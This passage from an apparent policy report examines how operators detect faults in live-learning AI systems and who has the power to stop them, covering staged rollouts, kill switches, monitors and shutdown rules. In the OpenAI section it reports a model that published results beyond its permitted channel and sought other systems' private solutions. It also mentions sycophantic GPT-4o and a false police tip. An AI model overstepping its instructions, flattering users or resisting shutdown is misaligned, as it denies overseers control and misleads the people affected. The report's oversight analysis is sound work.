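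| Gemini | Inaccurate historical images | Images of people | All other functions |
| BabyQ | Disloyal political answers | The chatbot on QQ | A version on the developer's site |
| Tessa | Diet advice | The whole chatbot | Nothing |
| Grok | Sexualised images of real people | Some images, on X | The app and website |

### Why public anger is useful

Outsiders can notice a harm that the operator never thought to measure. OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery in April 2025, but users recognised it almost immediately. NEDA did not know that Tessa could write its own answers, so it had no reason to test them. Maxwell found the problem in a single conversation.

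A company's formal assessment of harm can also be badly wrong. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports, which European law requires. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Those reports would have given X no reason to trigger a stop.

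Users also find faults quickly because there are so many of them. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and a fault produces a shocking reply in one of every 10,000. About 1,000 people will see such a reply on the first day, and if 1% of them post a screenshot, there will be ten posts. Staff who checked 1,000 random conversations a day would find, on average, one such reply every ten days.

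### What public anger misses

A screenshot shows that a chatbot gave a shocking reply, but not how often it does so. If a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and, when working normally, gives a shocking reply in one of every million, ten people a day will see one. If one in a hundred of them posts a screenshot, a screenshot will appear about every ten days. Ten separate screenshots in a day are good evidence of a fault, but one is not, even if a million people share it. Raghavan said he could not promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing. If a company shut its chatbot off after every such output, the chatbot would rarely be running.

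Some harms produce no single visible incident. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns a "rabbit hole" effect, which builds up over many videos. Facebook's ranking faults were also hard to see because they developed slowly. Each Robodebt victim received a demand that looked like a private matter with the government, and Redden and colleagues note that victims had to prove they did not owe the money.

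Other victims don't know they have anything to complain about. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography, including people named on pages that advertised tools for making it. They criticise European rules for applying only after the harm occurs and relying on victims to find and report the images.

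A company that responds only to embarrassment has an incentive to hide a problem instead of fixing it. Grok's image restrictions fit this pattern, since they were tightest where everyone could see the images and did not cover private use.

A small group can organise public anger, and that anger may be about a stop rather than a fault in the system. The #keep4o posts Lai studied from the campaign's first nine days came from only 381 accounts, yet OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it.

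### A mixed rule

An operator can use complaints to decide when to look and evidence of harm to decide how much to stop. In practice, the rule could work like this:

1. Staff count separate incidents, not posts or accounts, and compare the count with its usual level.
2. When the count jumps, they freeze any learning, save the logs and try to reproduce the fault. For the gravest harms, such as sexual images of children, one credible report is enough.
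3. They check a random sample of outputs, including private ones, to estimate how common the fault is.
4. They restrict the faulty function if that would contain the harm, and shut down the whole system if it would not. If they miss a fixed deadline, the restriction takes effect automatically.

The earlier invented costs show why a complaint might justify a freeze but not a shutdown. In that example, the operator should freeze the system once the probability of harm passes about 0.6% and shut it down above about 18%. Suppose one update in 200 is harmful, and a surge of complaints is ten times as likely after a harmful update as after a harmless one. The odds of harm after a surge are then

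$$\frac{0.005}{0.995} \times 10 \approx 0.05,$$

which is a probability of about 4.8%. If staff then reproduce the fault, and they are 20 times as likely to succeed when the update really is harmful, the probability rises to about 50% and the operator should shut the system down. But if a hostile group can produce a surge whenever it likes, the surge says almost nothing about the update. The probability stays at 0.5%, just too low for a freeze.

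The inquiry into Grok could have been very short. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled 20,000 of its images and classed about 65% as sexualised, including 101 that showed children. At those rates, 100 random images would have been enough to reveal the general problem, and about 600 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one sexualised image of a child. X could have checked that many in an afternoon. Grok was not learning the behaviour, so a freeze would have achieved nothing, and X would have had to restrict the image feature instead.

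The October complaint about Tessa would have led staff to ask more questions about food and weight. They might have found the new feature months earlier, if Cass had already installed it. Gemini would probably have received the same restriction that Google chose, since pausing one function had few downsides. BabyQ would have stayed on, but only if Tencent had been free to ignore the political pressure.

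The rule has two serious weaknesses. Complaints can't start an inquiry into a harm that nobody notices, so the operator still needs random checks and separate monitoring of vulnerable groups. An inquiry can also become an excuse for delay, especially if the company that profits from the system judges the evidence. The automatic deadline helps with delay, but it doesn't stop a company from calling the risk low despite clear evidence.

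### How to test the rule

Neither study of abandoned systems tested this kind of rule. Researchers could start by testing the rules on old incidents. They would give reviewers only the information available on each day and ask when each rule would have stopped the system. The incidents would have to include complaint surges that turned out to be harmless and harms that never reached the press, and companies hold most of those records.

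An operator could also plant harmless faults in a test service, stage organised campaigns of false complaints, and measure how often each rule triggered a stop in response to each. This would show whether staff can tell faults from false complaints, though they might be more alert than usual if they knew about the test.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. Whenever complaints about a moderate problem surged, researchers would randomly assign staff to follow either the mixed rule or their usual procedure. They would then compare the two by how many harmful outputs users received and how many hours of service users lost needlessly. They would have to exclude grave harms, because nobody should choose the response to those at random.

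Such a trial would need many incidents. If 30% of real faults last more than a week under the usual procedure and the mixed rule halves that share, researchers would need about 120 real faults under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few companies have that many, so several would have to pool their records. If the mixed rule stopped well-publicised faults sooner but left private ones running just as long, the people harmed by private faults, who most need a different trigger, would be no better protected than if embarrassment alone set off the stop.

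## Does releasing a change in stages catch failures early?

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers around the world at once. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million machines were crashing. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to one machine in a thousand first, it could have stopped after about 8,500 crashed.

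Companies usually protect against failures with a staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of users first and to more if measurements stay good. This works very well for faults that break things immediately, but less well for harm that is rare, develops slowly or pleases the people it affects. A live-learning system can cause all three kinds of harm.

### How a staged rollout works

KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe the automatic checks that every change to Meta's live code or settings has to pass. A typical release goes like this:

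1. Meta installs the change for a first group, such as a few servers or one small region. Engineers call this trial a canary.
2. The checking software picks a comparison group of similar servers that still run the old version. Traffic varies with the hour and the day of the week, and comparing both groups at the same moment cancels this out.
3. The software tracks warning measures in both groups, such as crashes, errors and memory use. Each has a threshold.
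4. It waits for a set time so that problems have a chance to appear.
5. If a measure passes its threshold, most of Meta's release systems automatically restore the old version, while some pause and call an engineer. Otherwise the release moves on to a larger group and the checks start again.

The waiting time is a compromise because some faults appear only after hours of traffic, but a longer wait delays the releases queued behind this one. Every false alarm makes the queue longer.

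Meta's engineers can now replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see which real incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. With this and other improvements, the company cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. KL and colleagues don't report what happened to the share of real faults caught, which matters because making checks less sensitive also reduces false alarms.

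### What Microsoft and LinkedIn found

Older work from Microsoft has better figures on how soon problems appear. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, recommend four groups of increasing size:

| Group | Number of users | Waiting time | What the change must do to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Up to several hundred | Up to 1 week | Work, without worsening a warning measure by about 10% |
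| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | The same, without reducing use of the product |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Help users, without worsening any important measure |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Bring gains that outweigh any losses |

Within each group, Microsoft gives the change to a random selection of users and compares them with the rest. This randomised comparison can often detect effects of less than 1%, whereas comparing the weeks before and after a release reliably detects only effects of about 10% or more.

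Xia and colleagues examined hundreds of rollouts of Microsoft's Office apps in 2018. In the two smallest groups, 35% of rollouts significantly moved a warning measure, 79% of them within three days and the rest within seven. Some were probably false alarms, because the study tested each measure at the 1% significance level. With 20 independent measures, about 18% of harmless changes would move at least one by chance. In the two larger groups, about 30% of rollouts still moved a warning measure, mostly by amounts too small to detect in the earlier, smaller groups.

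Xia and colleagues also estimate that a second week in the early groups would have revealed a problem in only another 3% of rollouts. But they assume that an effect is the same size in both weeks, so the estimate leaves out harm that takes longer than a week to develop.

Users' comments are not enough to judge a change. In 2017, outside volunteers praised a new default view in Word for Android phones. In a randomised comparison, people who edited documents used the app more with the new view, but they made up only about 30% of users. The others, who only read documents, used it less, and Microsoft redesigned the feature.

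LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year when Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, set out rules for widening them. Their software chooses among steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. The small steps limit the damage from a bad change. The 50% step lasts at least a week and measures the effect, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. If a share $q$ of users gets the change, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to

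$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)},$$

which is over five times as large at 5% as at 50%.

A long trial on a small group can do more damage than a short one on a large group. Suppose a change cuts revenue by 1%. Showing it to 10% of users for two weeks costs as much as showing it to everyone for 1.4 days, and according to Xu and colleagues it would not produce enough data to detect the loss. Showing it to half of users for two days costs only as much as showing it to everyone for one day, and does produce enough data. This reasoning suits revenue, which a company can earn back, but it would be a poor reason to give half of all users a chatbot that might encourage self-harm.

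Xu and colleagues tested the software by replaying 484 past experiments. After one day of a 5% trial, it would have widened 58% of them, and a full week of data would not have reversed any of those decisions. In a replay of the whole process, it stopped 29% before they reached half of users. But every experiment in the replay had originally run at 50% for at least a week, so the sample left out changes that staff had stopped sooner because they were going badly. The software also recommends widening a release if seven days pass without clear evidence either way, but an operator worried about serious harm would want it to recommend against widening in that case.

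### How many sessions rule out a rare harm?

Suppose a company tries a new version of a chatbot in $n$ independent sessions and finds no case of a particular harm. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

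Ruling out a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions takes about 300,000 sessions without a case. A thousand employees with five sessions a day each would need 60 days to reach that total. A service with 10 million sessions a day would need three days if the first group received 1% of sessions, or about seven hours if it received 10%.

If the harm occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the trial itself will cause about three cases. That is still far better than a full release, which would cause about 100 a day.

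The 300,000 sessions are a minimum, because that figure assumes reviewers check every session and catch every case. If they miss half of the cases, the company needs 600,000 sessions. If one case turns up, it needs about 470,000 in total to rule out the same rate. If the old version sometimes causes the harm too, the company has to compare two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one case in 100,000 sessions to two, at the usual level of statistical significance, it needs about 2.4 million sessions with each version.

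A short trial can therefore show that a new version doesn't crash, but it can't show that the version won't occasionally do something terrible.

### Updates that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, have all published detailed accounts of outages caused by changes that reached everyone at once. These were software faults, and no system had learned them from its users. In each case the company had released one part of the system gradually and sent another part everywhere:

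| Outage | Released gradually | Sent everywhere at once | Time until the main fix | Time until services recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | The security program | Data on new attack techniques | 78 minutes | About 10 days |
| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | New code | Data on usage limits | 40 minutes | Up to 5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Database permissions | A bot-detection file | 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |
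| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | A larger memory buffer | An order to switch off a testing tool | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike released new versions of its security program first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everybody else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company sent data on new attack techniques separately and without stages, so that customers got it quickly.

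The program had contained a hidden fault since February 2024. Updates of a certain type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Four earlier updates of this type caused no trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never looked it up. The July update required a specific value, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing 21st piece.

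TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the crashes affected under 1% of all Windows devices, but these included machines at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the update protected only machines that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online. The company has since started releasing these updates in stages too, with a wait after each stage.

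Google's staged release also failed to catch a fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's notice that reproduces Google's incident report, says that on May 29 Google began a region-by-region release of new code for checking usage limits. The release went smoothly because nothing yet triggered the faulty part of the code. On June 12 someone added a policy with blank fields, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the program that read it crashed everywhere.

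Google had included a "red button" for switching that part of the code off. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it after 40. But in one large region, so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Gmail, Google Docs and Google Meet were among the products affected, and their problems ended about five hours after the start (Google, 2025).

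The Cloudflare outage of November 18 comes closest to live learning, because it involved a file that Cloudflare automatically rebuilt every five minutes and sent to its whole network. A machine-learning model used the file to judge whether visitors to a website were people or bots. Cloudflare updated it this often because attackers change their tactics quickly. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, gives the timeline, in UTC:

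- 11:05: engineers began changing permissions in a database. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the number of entries in the file. It then exceeded the limit of 200 that Cloudflare's software could handle.
- 11:28: the first errors reached customers' traffic.
- 11:31: an automatic test detected the problem.
- 14:24: staff stopped the system from making and sending new files.
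- 14:30: an older file was in place across the network, and most services worked again.
- 17:06: the last services recovered.

Detecting the failure took three minutes, but stopping it took almost three hours. Cloudflare (2025) later counted only about two hours and ten minutes of failures, but by either count, most of the time was spent on diagnosis.

The gradual database change made diagnosis harder. The query ran every five minutes, and it produced a good or bad file depending on whether the part of the database it ran on had the new permissions. Each file went to every server, so the whole network failed and recovered together. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence. If the company had sent each file to a few servers first, a bad file would have broken only those servers, and staff would have seen that the file was the cause.

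A staged rollout only protects against changes that go through it. The operator of a live-learning system therefore has to stage new memories, instructions, adapters and reward rules as well as new weights. A harmless-looking update to one of these can also trigger a latent fault in another.

### Rehearsing the kill switch

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare caused another outage by using a kill switch. On December 5, 2025, it was gradually enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so staff decided to turn the tool off. The kill switch they used was designed to disable faulty security rules quickly, and it sent the order to every server within seconds.

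Cloudflare (2025) says that staff had used the switch several times before and followed the written procedure. But nobody had applied it to a rule that runs other rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then crashed when it looked for the rule's results. The bug had been in the code for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) attributes the outage to a system designed to improve reliability.

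An operator should therefore test the switch on every kind of component it is meant to stop, starting with a small share of servers. For a live-learning system, the operator should also practice freezing each form of learning, restoring an old checkpoint while users are mid-conversation, and restarting the service, which Google's experience shows needs practice too.

A rehearsal can also reveal that the stop depends on something that will fail in the same emergency. Cloudflare's staff used the company's own security products to reach its internal tools, so a large outage could lock them out. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on April 7, 2026. The company has also begun releasing most settings changes gradually, with automatic rollback.

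Gradual release is harder to justify for the kill switch itself. If a chatbot is giving dangerous advice, testing the shutdown on 1% of servers first leaves the other 99% running during the test. Operators can instead test the shutdown in rehearsals, when nothing is wrong.

### What live learning adds

A live-learning system may change before a staged trial ends. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a trial even for a change to a model's written instructions, and suggests giving the change to 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, five to ten new versions would be ready by the end of that trial. About 34 versions would be ready by the end of LinkedIn's week at 50%.

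The operator could hold back new versions until the trial ends, but that would give up most of the benefit of fast learning. It could run several trials at once, but they would have to share the traffic. Suppose a service with 10 million sessions a day reserves 5% of them for trials. Testing one version on 300,000 sessions would take about 14 hours, and testing ten versions at once, with 300,000 sessions each, would take six days. The operator could also enlarge the first group, but then it would no longer be small. To fit 300,000 sessions into five hours, the operator would have to give every new version to about 14% of users.

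*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the operator to freeze a version before its trial. If the version has to keep adapting during the trial, each result counts as a new candidate, unless the operator has separately justified the learning method. The paper also requires a stop condition and a person or body with authority to stop the trial. Under this rule, a company that wants five-hour updates has to show that its whole learning process is safe, because it can't properly test each version.

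Some evidence suggests that trials aren't worth the delay. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for retraining models on 13 streams of changing data, eight real and five partly artificial. One rule put every retrained model through a two-stage trial before it could replace the old one. When retraining counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, dropping the trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with deliberately corrupted data, the trial triggered rollbacks, but simpler retraining rules still did better.

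Part of the problem is that correct answers arrive late and the data keep changing during the trial, so the comparison is out of date by the time it ends. But Sadeghian and colleagues count every wrong prediction as equally bad. The case for trials is much stronger when one mistake can do far more harm than a slightly outdated model.

The first group to receive a change also affects what the system learns. Cloudflare now sends some updates to its free customers before its paying ones. If a company did the same with a live-learning chatbot, free customers' reactions would shape the version that paying customers received later. Such a group's reactions can be misleading, as they were with the volunteers who liked the new Word view.

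The comparison group can pick up the fault too. If the operator trains the next version on feedback from both groups and gives it to both, anything harmful the model learned from the first group will reach the comparison group. The difference between the groups then shrinks, and the alarm is less likely to sound even though more people are affected. To avoid this, the operator has to keep the comparison group on a frozen version.

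A frozen comparison group would also help catch slow harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed a similar group of exempt users for recommenders. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for over a month to see whether an effect lasts. A model that updates every five hours would go through 144 updates in 30 days, and the comparison would show their combined effect but not which update was responsible.

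Waiting longer doesn't help if the operator is watching the wrong measure, as OpenAI was when the flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its A/B test. Live learning makes this worse, because training may reward the same behaviour that the trial measures, and the fault then looks like a success at every stage. The operator needs some warning measures that aren't part of the reward, such as independent reviewers' ratings of a random sample of conversations.

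LinkedIn's software also treats a large change in either direction as a risk, because Xu and colleagues had seen many cases in which a rising measure turned out to signal a problem. A chatbot company could likewise hold back any version whose ratings jump unexpectedly until staff have read enough conversations to find out why.

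## Who inside the company should be able to stop it?

Holding back a version because its ratings look too good will annoy the people who worked to raise them, so someone needs the authority to do it anyway. A company can give that authority to an automatic rule, the engineer on duty, a safety team or its executives. These options differ in speed and in the mistakes they tend to produce.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Incentive | Typical error |
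|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Seconds | Only what it measures | None, but somebody chose its threshold | Stops harmless surges and misses harm it doesn't measure |
| Engineer on duty | Minutes, if somebody is awake | Recent changes and the state of the system | To avoid blame for an outage | Repairs the system while it is running |
| Safety team | Hours or days | Which behaviour is dangerous | To prevent harm, at little cost to itself | Warns without being able to act, or stops too readily |
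| Executives or board | Hours to weeks | Customers, contracts and the law | Revenue, growth and reputation | Waits until the harm is public |

Speed matters even in a moderate failure. In the earlier example, a fault does $50,000 of harm an hour and a needless shutdown costs $200,000. If the fault is real, waiting four hours for a meeting costs as much as the needless shutdown the meeting is supposed to prevent.

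Engineers can act within minutes, but they have a personal reason to hesitate, because an individual can be blamed for an outage more easily than for a fault left running. A safety team is more likely to recognise when a friendly answer is dangerous, but it may lack the authority to act. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had misgivings.

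Executives can weigh things the others don't see, such as a hospital that depends on the service, but they have also promised investors growth and may be reluctant to shut the system off. A board meets too rarely to stop most failures in time, but it can approve the rules beforehand and, if nobody uses them, ask why.

### The cord at Toyota

Car factories have the best-known example of junior staff with the power to stop work. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, every Toyota worker may stop the production line if they think quality is at risk. The worker pulls a cord or presses a button, which sets off a signalling system called the andon. Lean Blog (2007) quotes a BBC report in which a worker, Laura Wilshire, pulls the cord over a badly fitted seatbelt in a Camry. Five colleagues help find the cause and fix it.

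Most pulls don't stop the line. Lean Blog, a site about Toyota's methods, describes the steps in several articles:

1. The worker pulls the cord on a mere suspicion. A yellow light comes on and the line keeps moving.
2. A team leader arrives within seconds to help, as Lean Blog (2014) saw at Toyota's plant in San Antonio.
3. If they solve the problem before the line reaches its next fixed stopping point, it never stops. Lean Blog (2026) therefore describes the pull as a stop request.
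4. If they don't, the light turns red and the line stops. Lean Blog (2024) adds that this halts only one segment, because buffers between segments keep the others running.

On Toyota's automated lines, the equipment detects a fault and stops itself, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026). So Toyota uses both an automatic rule and the judgement of the person nearest the work.

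What happens by default matters more than the cord itself. After a worker pulls it, the line will stop unless somebody solves the problem. When an alarm goes off in a software company, the system usually keeps running unless somebody acts. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails had no effect because nobody was required to answer them.

Estimates of how often workers pull the cord vary widely. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that gave 2,000 pulls a week at one Toyota plant and about two at Ford. Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing*, a training company's blog post, gives 5,000 pulls a day at Toyota's Kentucky plant, or 2.5 per vehicle built. The two Toyota figures may come from different plants, years or ways of counting, and neither shows how many pulls stopped the line. Even the lower figure is about a thousand times Ford's. Ford's cars are very unlikely to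 have had a thousand times fewer problems, so its workers presumably let most of them pass.

A likely reason is how others treat the person who pulls the cord. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) argues that workers will use the cord only if their team treats a false alarm "as a good catch instead of an interruption". It is rational for workers to stay quiet if their supervisor responds with irritation.

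A company could copy this arrangement for a live-learning system's updates. Any employee could flag a problem, and the company would hold back the next update unless someone resolved the flag first. If updates came as often as Composer's, a flag would take effect within five hours, and users would keep the current version in the meantime. If that version is doing harm, staff need a faster way to stop it. A chatbot's fault may also be harder to notice than a problem with the seatbelt on a car line, because it may be visible only across thousands of conversations.

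### Incident command and error budgets

Software companies have their own established practice for emergencies. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of its guidance on keeping services reliable, recommends setting a clear line of command, defining roles, keeping a running record of the work and declaring incidents "early and often". An incident commander coordinates the response while a technical lead directs the search for the fault. Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), which draws on experience at Google, calls giving both jobs to one person "a recipe for trouble", because people find it hard to switch between them.

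Knight's staff searched for the cause while the losses grew. A commander who isn't looking for the cause is better placed to ask whether the system should keep running in the meantime, but needs the power to order a stop without finding an executive first.

Google's *Managing Incidents* describes keeping a live incident document as the commander's most important duty. For a live-learning system, that document should record which checkpoint was in service, when learning stopped and who gave each order.

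If many employees can stop the system, some may misuse that power. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround* describes teams that declare incidents to get resources or cooperation from other departments. A team that had lost an argument over a launch could similarly misuse a stop button. Great Circle suggests reviewing the last dozen or so incidents to check whether each was really an emergency. It also recommends giving people another way to get help, such as Google's "Code Yellow", which raises the priority of a serious problem that isn't an incident.

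Google's engineers use an error budget to settle part of the argument in advance. If a service is meant to work 99.9% of the time, the other 0.1%, about 43 minutes in 30 days, is its budget for failures. The team can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once outages have used it up, the team stops most releases and works on reliability.

A chatbot company could set a similar budget for harm. Suppose 0.1% of replies are normally harmful, and the company freezes learning if the average over the past 30 days passes 0.12%. A fault that tripled the daily rate to 0.3% would reach that limit after three days. That is far slower than the statistical alarms described earlier, so the budget could not replace them, but it would catch a run of small failures that staff had excused one by one. It would miss a lasting rise to 0.11%, and it would count a rude reply the same as one encouraging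 self-harm unless the company weighted them differently.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents behind the decision. In one, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it also published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method. In the other, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on.

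OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. Before restoring limited access, the company did the following:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which it had been doing badly.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.
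- It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

In the weeks after access returned, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. But it had judged its own test and published no numerical threshold for the safeguards to meet. The replay was also imperfect because the model might not repeat the same actions.

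In its account, OpenAI says only that "we paused" access. It doesn't name a person or team, or give dates for the first incident or the pause, so outsiders can't tell from the account how long the decision took or whether an engineer, a safety team or an executive made it. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by pausing, because the model was in limited internal use and no paying customer lost access. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a popular product.

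The new monitor lets the user decide whether to restart, so they can continue the session if the alarm looks false. This is reasonable for minor alarms, and OpenAI says it has been tuning the system to interrupt less. But the user also wants the task finished, so they may dismiss an alarm they should heed, as Citigroup's trader did by clicking "OK" when given a similar choice.

A separate pause in 2026 set OpenAI back more, as it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Sam Altman explained that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". The word "felt" suggests that OpenAI relied on judgement more than a fixed threshold.

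Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and that a significant number stayed paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* describes new monitoring that checks every word fragment a model produces and escalates concerns. SmarterX reports that this monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watches, and that the target is to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a company that updates its model every five hours met that target, staff would often have time to hold back the next version, provided that whoever received the alert had the authority to order it.

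### Microsoft's emergency brake

Two Microsoft documents from 2026 address whether a model can be stopped at all. One, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes "loss of control" among the risks it tracks. It defines this as a model's ability to undermine human control, through means such as adaptive or self-reinforcing mechanisms, until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

The other document is Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, which covers the models Microsoft builds itself. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), a model must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and any AI systems it delegates work to must also obey shutdown instructions. Without that second rule, an operator could stop the main agent and leave its helpers running. Microsoft put the draft out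 for six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

A rule that a company trains into a model is less secure if the model keeps learning. Later updates could make the model less likely to stop when told to, just as they can weaken its refusals. This is a good reason to put the off switch outside the model, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued for this for other reasons.

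In a post on X on October 10, Nadella wrote that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", which he called an emergency brake. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, sets out the reasoning. Companies can't trace what a model does to particular training data or weights, yet they give it sensitive data and let it take important actions. Nadella therefore wants them to treat it like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and to limit its access, log its actions and contain it from the start, whatever its maker has assured them. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) places the post after a series of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in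 a police homicide case.

Microsoft has a commercial interest here, because it sells software that companies use to control what AI can reach. The argument is still sound, but "an authorized person" leaves open who should have the authority. Nadella was addressing companies that deploy models, often ones made by others. Such a company can pause its own agents and cut off their access, but it usually can't restore an earlier checkpoint or stop the learning, because the maker controls both. The maker can do both for every customer, but it may know little about what an agent is doing inside one customer's systems. A live-learning service used by other businesses therefore needs an authorized person on each side and a way for them to reach each other at any hour.

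The shutoff control also needs at least two settings, an immediate stop and a pause that saves the agent's state. Immediately stopping an agent that is halfway through moving records from one database to another may leave both databases inconsistent. Pausing it is safer in that case, but too slow if it is deleting the records.

Other promises are looser. In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, said in an interview that the company would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence*, 2025). The pledge concerns development, and it depends on executives recognising such a system in time.

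In May 2025, after an earlier Grok failure, xAI promised a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Two months later, the change that led Grok to praise Hitler went live late at night, and staff noticed the bad replies only the next morning. The delay may mean that few replies were bad before then or that nobody was looking. Either way, a night team needs permission to switch something off, and a promise to monitor doesn't give it that permission.

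### Rules or judgement?

The best argument for fixed rules is that people agree on them before anybody has a product to defend. In the earlier example, a company that bore only a tenth of the harm had a threshold of 53%, while the threshold for everyone together was 10%. During an incident, managers are under pressure to use the higher figure. If they have already written down 10%, they at least have to explain why they are ignoring it.

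But the quality of a rule depends on the company's reasons for writing it, and the same company could write 53% into the rule. It could also loosen a good rule later and forget to tighten it again, as Citigroup did. A company can reduce that danger by making every loosened threshold expire after a few weeks unless somebody renews it.

Judgement is essential when the failure is new. No threshold on OpenAI's existing tests would have led it to pause the long-running model, because those tests had not captured the behaviour. The company concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Live learning makes this harder because each update can move the system further from what the rule was written to handle.

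These arguments support using the rule as a minimum. Reaching the threshold always triggers the stop, and no one may override it, but people may stop the system earlier on evidence that the rule doesn't cover. This keeps most of the protection against commercial pressure, because pressure during an incident is nearly always pressure to carry on.

A shutdown threshold makes some needless stops harder to avoid, so the company needs a way to override it. The override should be slow and uncomfortable to use, and should require a written reason and the signature of someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the product. Often that person can order a freeze instead of a shutdown. If overrides become routine, the threshold is probably wrong, and the company should change it openly, between incidents.

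### Many to stop, few to restart

A company has good reason to let many people stop a system but only a few restart it. One person may see at a glance that the system is doing something dangerous, but showing that the fault is gone can take hundreds of thousands of sessions. The EU's rule on repeated trades already works this way, since the stop is automatic but only a designated employee can lift it.

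Suppose 20 employees watch a chatbot, and each has a 10% chance of recognising a particular fault on the first day. If any of them can stop the chatbot, the chance that someone does so that day is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$. The chance would be lower if they all looked at the same charts, since they would tend to miss the same things.

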